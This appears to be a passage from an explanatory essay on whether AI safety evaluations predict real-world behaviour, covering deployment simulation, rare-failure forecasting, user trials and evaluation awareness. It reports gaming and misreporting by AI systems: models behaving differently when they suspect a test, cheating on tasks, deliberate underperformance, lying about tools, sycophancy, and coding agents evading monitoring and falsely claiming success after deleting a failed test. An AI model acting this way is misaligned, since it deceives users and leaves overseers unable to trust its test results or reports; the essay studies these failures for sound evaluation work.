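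A model's test score can improve without its harm rate falling when engineers train it on the test or on messages very like it. Suppose the score improves from 0.8% to 0.4%, but the new version also has a longer memory and gets worse in long conversations, so its harm rate rises from 1.8% to 2.2%. Someone who saw only the score would think the chatbot had become twice as safe.

Catching regressions, which are faults introduced by an update, requires even less evidence that the test measures real harm. If the count of harmful answers jumps from 8 to 40 in 1,000 after an update, the developer should investigate, whatever the relationship between the test and real harm. A rise from 8 to 12 could easily be due to chance. An unchanged count is weak reassurance, because the update may have damaged something the test does not cover.

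Comparisons between different companies' models are riskier, since the gap can vary a great deal from one model to another. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes very accurate. It can work well for comparing calibration methods on one model, because the second term may hardly change. Across chat models, however, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so ranking models by Brier score mostly ranked them by accuracy. The correlation was 0.20 for a measure of the calibration error alone.

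Ren and colleagues doubt that people will respect such limits on a proxy's use. They report that early researchers on image recognition had measures of robustness that controlled for capability, and that later work moved away from them. They would prefer that designers build this control into the measure itself, as the calibration error does. That is safer where such a measure exists, but nobody has an equivalent for self-harm.

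Salaudeen and colleagues would require stronger evidence for claims that could do more harm if false. The developer can reasonably run the 1,000 messages after every update with no validation beyond checking the grader. But it should ask clinicians to read some of the long conversations before it tells the public that fewer than 1% of them contain a harmful answer.

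## How well do evaluation results predict what happens in use?

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can check whether the tests predicted its behaviour. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series in a study published in June 2026, in which Williams and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting how a new model would misbehave. One used existing OpenAI tests made up of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. The other, called deployment simulation, used the new model to replay ordinary conversations.

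### Replaying real conversations

The team takes a conversation with the previous model, picks one of the user's messages and deletes everything after it. The new model writes the next answer. Automated graders check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as unsafe help with self-harm or lying about what a tool returned, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

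The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the main results for GPT-5.4 are blind forecasts, but they came too late to inform the release decision.

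The most quoted result covers 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%), about what guessing would achieve.

The comparison is a little unfair to the prompts. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10. The simulation still looks better, but this is based on only ten cases.

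The same data include a category close to the self-harm example. The middle column below shows the share of challenging self-harm prompts that led to an unsafe answer. The last column counts unsafe self-harm answers among all the model's answers to users.

| Model | Unsafe answers to test prompts | Unsafe answers in use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
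| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell by about three-quarters on the test but by only a third in use. When the test result got worse with GPT-5.1, the rate in use stayed almost the same. A developer who used the test scores to measure users' exposure would have overestimated both the decline with GPT-5.1 and the improvement with GPT-5.4. The prompts are meant to put the model under stress, and OpenAI still uses them for that.

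### How large are the errors?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors are roughly ten times larger. Here are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

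| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(The figures for GPT-5.2 include a small statistical adjustment, which is why self-harm is 5.1 here and 5.0 above.)

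The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its forecast was much worse for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

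The self-harm forecast got the direction of change from the adjusted GPT-5.2 figure wrong, possibly by chance. The team had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, so a forecast of 5.5 in 100,000 represents only about 11 unsafe answers. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the error on emotional reliance, where the forecast was three times too low. That category covers answers that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, a gradual harm that does not show up in single test messages.

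A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Deployment simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behavior more accurately than this simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but was no better overall on the preregistered test. Its advantage was clearer where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with better predictions in 8 of 11 such categories, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change.

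The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only their order would get a high correlation without predicting any change in the rates. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 answers and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4.

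Deployment simulation is therefore most useful as a warning of large changes. Such a warning gives a developer reason to investigate, as the forecast for lying about tools would have done. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the same method did not predict the rise in calculator hacking.

### Where do the errors come from?

The team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference between the replay and real use must come mainly from the simulated environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same. The team then compared this replay with one where GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2, which isolates the effect of using older conversations.

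Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the answers with different software from the product's, which it has since fixed. This is encouraging, but the team still has to show on a later release that the forecasts improve.

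Tool use is harder to reproduce because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. It gives that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some services.

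The team tested the simulation on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it; chance would give 50%. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in simulated sessions were also close to those in real ones. This is better evidence that the simulation gives accurate forecasts, because a simulation can be convincing without forecasting accurately.

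Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases. This is accurate enough to give a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to check a 1% limit.

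### What does the comparison validate?

Comparing forecasts with later use provides predictive evidence of criterion validity, which few evaluations have. This evidence helps to validate deployment simulation for one population, people who use OpenAI's "Thinking" models in ChatGPT and let the company use their data. The main study excluded business customers, other companies' applications, coding agents and conversations with attached files. A developer whose chatbot serves a mental-health charity can't assume that its forecasts would have errors of the same size.

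The outcome in this comparison is also a grader's label (B), not harm to a person (H). The same graders label both sides, so the agreement may look better than it is.

The simulation replays only one answer. It can start late in a long conversation, which makes it much more realistic than a single message and makes the model far less likely to classify it as a test. But the old model wrote the earlier answers, so the replay can't show whether the new model would have led the user somewhere worse over 50 messages. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, so it kept to one.

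The team also searches the simulated answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. It found that this search would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is an advantage over fixed prompts, but the example is a single, fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about when it tried the search.

### Can small samples predict rare failures?

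OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, though rarer failures still add up when a model has many users.

One way to go lower is to look for near misses. If a model answers a dangerous request safely, a tester who collects one answer records a success, even if the model would have failed on one try in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance, p, for each request, and then study the requests with the highest values. They convert p into a score:

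ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

One forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends it to predict how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the cutoff for the riskiest 1% is a chance of 1 in a million. If p is the chance of a harmful answer, then −ln p is 13.8 for the riskiest request in 100 and 9.2 for the riskiest in 1,000, so it shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, −ln p will be 6.1 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A tester who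 collected one answer per request would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers in the original 1,000, but 100,000 requests should include one that gets a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, which in the invented example would run from 0.17% to 17%. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

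The method also assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. In these experiments they did, because a language model wrote all of them and the "deployment" was a larger sample. The results therefore support extrapolating to more requests of the same kind, but not from single messages to long conversations. They also don't account for people trying to misuse a model, who will change their requests when the first ones fail.

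Estimating p takes the most computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first did it by brute force, sending 313 harmful requests to five small open models and collecting 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they took 10,000.

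Part of that jump could come from grading errors. If an automated grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. A tester who samples this heavily needs to read the flagged answers, at least for requests with only one or two.

To save computing, researchers can alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, and collect answers from that. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and count harmless answers as zero. The average over all the answers estimates how likely the original model is to give a harmful answer, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original directly. This requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders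 cannot do it for most commercial models.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised the estimate for Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one request is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare failure from the model's answers alone. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after three rounds 20% of the prompts cause the failure, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues tried this on answers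 that run on far too long or repeat themselves, using artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary as prompts. They warn readers not to treat the results as estimates of how often the failure happens in use.

No one has yet compared the forecasts from these methods for rare failures with real traffic, as Williams and colleagues did for deployment simulation.

### What do people achieve with a model?

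We could predict a chatbot's answers perfectly and still not know what people would do with them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario about someone with symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they thought were relevant. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

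The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had a model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
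| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the level of care about as well as chatbot users did, and their odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show why the models' knowledge did not reach users. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and when they missed it, the reason was often that people had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. People also failed to pick out the right suggestion from the several they received. The models were inconsistent too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

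Neither of the usual tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, predicted how well real people did with the models. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored under 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did in it. This is a serious problem for replacing trials with simulated users, including the simulated teenagers in Yu and colleagues' benchmark.

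The study took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much better. The participants were not ill, and may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache. Bean and colleagues think newer models would do better on the benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better. A better model might respond with questions about the missing symptoms, but a developer would have to test that with people.

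In a test for dangerous capability, the same gap can make a model look more dangerous than it is. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Many people worried that such a model could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

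The researchers randomly gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Everyone spent eight weeks on a set of laboratory tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. In the group with models, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the group without.

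The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The help was probably modest, and a very large effect is unlikely.

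Hong and colleagues suggest that models with such high scores gave novices so little help in the lab because beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong, and because some manual skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later analysed the transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

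If bad advice was much of the reason, a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence of how safe today's models are. The trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Benchmarks take much less time, but at least in 2025 they greatly overstated what beginners could do. Developers therefore have to decide about a new model using fast but indirect evidence from benchmarks, along with direct evidence from trials, which may be out of date.

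Some evaluators try to save time by running smaller trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared a pre-release version of its Beam model with another company's model. Beginners used the models to write a plan but did no laboratory work. Reflection says the results are not statistically significant and treats them as one piece of evidence among several, but it also concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to beginners. The trial was small and had an extreme outlier, so it could easily have missed a real effect and can't establish that conclusion.

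### When the tests looked fine and the release failed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. It explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

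The update had gone through OpenAI's normal checks. It did well on the automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the rest kept the old one. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

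OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believed the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

We have no reason to think that anybody ran the evaluations incorrectly. The requirement was missing, as it was for the pulse oximeter, and verification could not have revealed that. More troublingly, OpenAI had also tried the model on real users, which resembles validation, but the A/B test measured whether people liked the model. The company had just trained the model partly on whether people liked its answers, and a sycophantic model will do well in both the training and the test. The developer in the self-harm example could make the same mistake by judging its chatbot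 on user ratings, because a person in distress might rate a chatbot highly for agreeing that nobody else understands them.

The testers' unease was the best evidence OpenAI had of the model's sycophancy. Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results looked good.

Deployment simulation might have caught this failure, because it uses ordinary conversations and flattery often shows in a single answer. But someone would still have had to look for sycophancy, which is not one of the 20 categories. For emotional reliance, one of the closest categories, the simulation was off by a factor of three.

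### Do safeguards hold up in long conversations?

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period.

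The statement didn't say how often this happens or after how many messages. But a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so the statement should be taken seriously. It is relevant to the self-harm evaluation, which used only single messages. If the developer's model has the same weakness, the 0.8% score was measured under the easiest conditions, and the failure rate in long conversations could be well above the 1% limit.

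Replaying real conversations would help, but the developer would need to measure the failure rate in long ones separately. Suppose that 1% of all answers come late in very long conversations, and that the model fails ten times as often there. The overall failure rate would then be only 9% higher than without this problem. A typical forecast is wrong by much more than that, so the developer could forecast the overall rate accurately and never notice that the chatbot was failing far more often for the people who relied on it most.

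Even a separate figure for long conversations would measure only how the new model responds to a conversation that the old model had shaped. To see how the new model handles a whole conversation, the developer needs someone to talk to it from the start. A simulated user could do that cheaply, but the medical study gives little reason to expect it to behave like a person in distress.

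## Can a test stand in for real use if the model may recognise it?

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In the laboratory, engineers can run its tube into a measuring cylinder instead. If they reproduce the conditions that affect the pump, such as the fluid's thickness and the pressure in the line, they can expect the same flow as on the ward. Nurses in a trial may take more care because someone is watching them, but being watched doesn't change how the pump works. That is why simulated use can count towards validating a device.

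A language model's answer depends on the text it receives, and that text may contain signs of a test. For example, a tester's message may be tidier or more extreme than one from a person in distress. If the model responds to such signs, it behaves differently in the test than it would in real use.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

When the model in the self-harm evaluation receives one of the 1,000 messages, it may register internally that the message looks like a test, may mention this in its written reasoning, and may answer more carefully than it would for a real user. Only a change in the answer biases the score, by the amount labelled A − M in the earlier breakdown.

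Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model that is more careful in tests will look safer than it is. But a model might also take the test for a check on how well it follows instructions, or treat the scenario as fiction in which nobody can get hurt, and then give worse answers than it gives users.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates wording typical of tests from wording typical of real use. When this signal was used to distinguish a test prompt from a real one, it was right more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted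 which answers did. Some of the weakness in prediction is unavoidable, because all the prompts came from one test and nearly all the answers got the same score, which leaves little variation to predict.

A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning testing in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints, which are harmless notes about the kind of data a program expects, more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The gap between test and real use was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller replication. Testers therefore cannot rule out such a gap by searching the reasoning for mentions of testing. The experiment doesn't show how common these gaps are, because the researchers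 trained the models to behave this way.

### How often do models recognise tests?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in real ChatGPT use, in their replays of real conversations and in conventional tests. GPT-5.2 wrote all the answers, and separate copies of it examined them in three ways. One judged whether the full transcript came from a test. Another checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The third looked for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

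| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
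| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first column shows whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked directly and given the whole transcript, not whether it did so while answering. It seems to have relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

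Later models may be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

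Anthropic tried to measure something closer to a change in behaviour. For its system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model, investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test is linked to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that the card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This objection is fair, because the 43% figure doesn't tell readers whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

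### What happens when researchers change the model's awareness?

Some experiments find that tests make models look safer than they are. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. We would expect this if suspicion had been making it behave better, although suppressing such features may alter other things.

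*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment that changes only the prompt. Two Anthropic models attempted a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an added line explaining that the task belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

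In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a bias in the opposite direction. They studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared six models' success rates in safety evaluations with their rates in real situations that called for a similar decision. All six did worse in the evaluations, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the agents less safe than they were.

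The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. To find out whether such ideas affect behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at the objective by mentioning agent behaviour. This may partly explain its large effect on Fable 5.2.

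*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when its reasoning treated it as a test of safety. Testers who combine both kinds of reasoning into one "awareness rate" would miss this difference.

The effect of test awareness can vary from case to case, even within one study. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) includes examples in which a model at first refused a harmful request. Increasing the model's test awareness made it comply in one example, while reducing that awareness made it comply in another and left the refusal unchanged in a third. These examples can't show which effect is most common, but they are a good reason not to apply one correction to every score.

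### Is awareness harmless if behaviour stays the same?

If a model recognises every test but answers exactly as it would answer a user, A − M is zero and the score needs no correction. According to cheema, Anthropic's written principles for Claude take roughly this position: the model may point out a suspected test but should behave consistently either way. On this view, developers should worry less about a recognition rate of 96% and more about whether recognition changes the answers.

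Some evidence suggests that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test and behaving differently are only weakly linked in open models, although it examined only one model's behaviour in depth. Hsu and Arnesen also found that plainly announcing a test made no significant difference.

But it is hard to show that a model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the developer sends the model each self-harm request in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks real. The model fails on 0.8% of the requests that look like tests and 1.6% of those that look real. With 1,000 requests in each version, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect this doubling only a little over a third of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 2,900 requests in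 each version. So the developer could easily find "no significant difference" when there is a serious one.

The developer would also have to know that the model mistook the realistic version for real use. The model's reasoning may not mention a suspicion that it is being tested, and asking it directly could prompt one. A reassuring result for one model might not hold for the next, because the added line that barely affected Fable 5.1 had a large effect on its successor.

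OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares the released version of o3, one of the company's older models, with a version from late in its capabilities training. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% in the earlier version to 2.7% in the released one, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

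In another test, for deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. More thinking about oversight does not reliably go with better behaviour, so a tester can't use the amount of metagaming to correct a score.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

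In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from two Volkswagens and a BMW, all diesels, driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. The Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. In 2017, the European Union made a road test part of the approval of new car models, a change it had begun preparing before the scandal. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, to allow for measurement error and varied driving conditions.

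The researchers measured the same pollutant in both settings and found a difference, without needing to know how, or even whether, the software recognised the test. AI evaluators can make a similar comparison of failure rates in tests and in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Their measurements are less direct, because a portable analyser detects nitrogen oxides themselves, while an automated grader only labels answers.

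The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent, because a model can become sensitive to tests without anyone wanting it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to behave differently in order to pass. During part of o3's training on capabilities, the share of its answers in alignment tests that mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. A difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use therefore doesn't prove that the developer cheated, and investigators can't expect to find a line of code that explains it. The difference also doesn't necessarily make the model look better, as it always did for Volkswagen's cars.

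### Realistic tests, replays and measurement after release

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and many existing tests could be improved, since GPT-5.2 could identify them from their format. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not how realistic the surrounding scenario is. Adding convincing names and email addresses to a story may therefore do little if nobody would make the request at its centre. Testers also can't reliably check whether their changes have worked, because a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them.

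Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem. In the replays by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, and a new model continuing another model's conversations might be more suspicious. A model could also behave differently in replays and real use even if its awareness were similar in both.

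Replays have two other limits. Ordinary conversations rarely contain the situations that worry safety researchers most, such as an agent with a chance to sabotage its developer's work, so testers still have to construct those. OpenAI also acknowledges that outsiders can seldom get the private conversations that the best replays need.

Measurement after release is the closest equivalent of a road test, and outsiders can sometimes do it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. No one had to invent a plausible scenario, but the failures had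 already happened to users by the time anyone measured them.

Developers can turn such failures into tests for the next model. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model designed for long tasks led it to pause the model's internal use. It reports that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the tests predicted.

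Even real use is an imperfect guide to how a model behaves when it suspects nothing. GPT-5.2 judged about one real conversation in 20 to be a test, and a model may behave well only where it expects someone to be monitoring it. For the self-harm chatbot, though, the developer mainly needs to know how it treats the people who use it, whether or not it suspects a test. After release, the developer could run the same grader on real conversations that open with a message about self-harm. If 2% of the first answers were harmful, compared with 0.8% in the test, the test would have underestimated the rate of harmful answers. The developer could then send those same opening messages through the test setup. If the rate fell back to 0.8%, the difference would be due to the setup, which includes any signs of a test, rather than to what people wrote.

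## What can be validated when a model has no single intended use?

To validate a product, we need to know who will use it, where, and for what. The developer in the self-harm example knows that its product is a chatbot and has some idea of who will talk to it. A company that releases a general-purpose model may know very little of this, because its customers will use the model to write software, translate letters, discuss their health and do things the company has not thought of. Strictly speaking, nobody can validate such a model, because its developer has stated no use to validate it against.

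### Can we call a model safe if nobody has defined "unsafe"?

Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, extends this argument to any claim that a model is safe. The main example is a metal rod, which engineers rate for a certain load, length of time and range of temperatures, and then test. Because the rod could fail the test, a pass is informative. Manheim argues that language models have no equivalent rating, because nobody has specified what they must or must not do, or where people may use them. Testers who look for known kinds of failure therefore aren't comparing the model with any standard. Without a standard, according to Manheim, verifying a model's safety is "meaningless", and a model released with no clear limits on its use is unsafe.

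The last step is too strong, because if "safe" has no meaning without a standard, neither does "unsafe". The lack of a standard can show only that nobody has grounds to call a model safe, not that the model is unsafe.

One reply to Manheim makes a similar objection. If a rod in a car meets a safety standard, the same car with the same rod would be equally safe in a world where that standard didn't exist, although it would be foolish to use the rod there. Manheim accepted the distinction between whether a thing is safe and what we know about it, and offered the narrower thesis that people can't claim a system is safe in some respect if they can't say what being unsafe in that respect would involve. This thesis is much easier to defend, and it still creates a problem for developers, since a model might be perfectly safe even if its developer has no way to show it.

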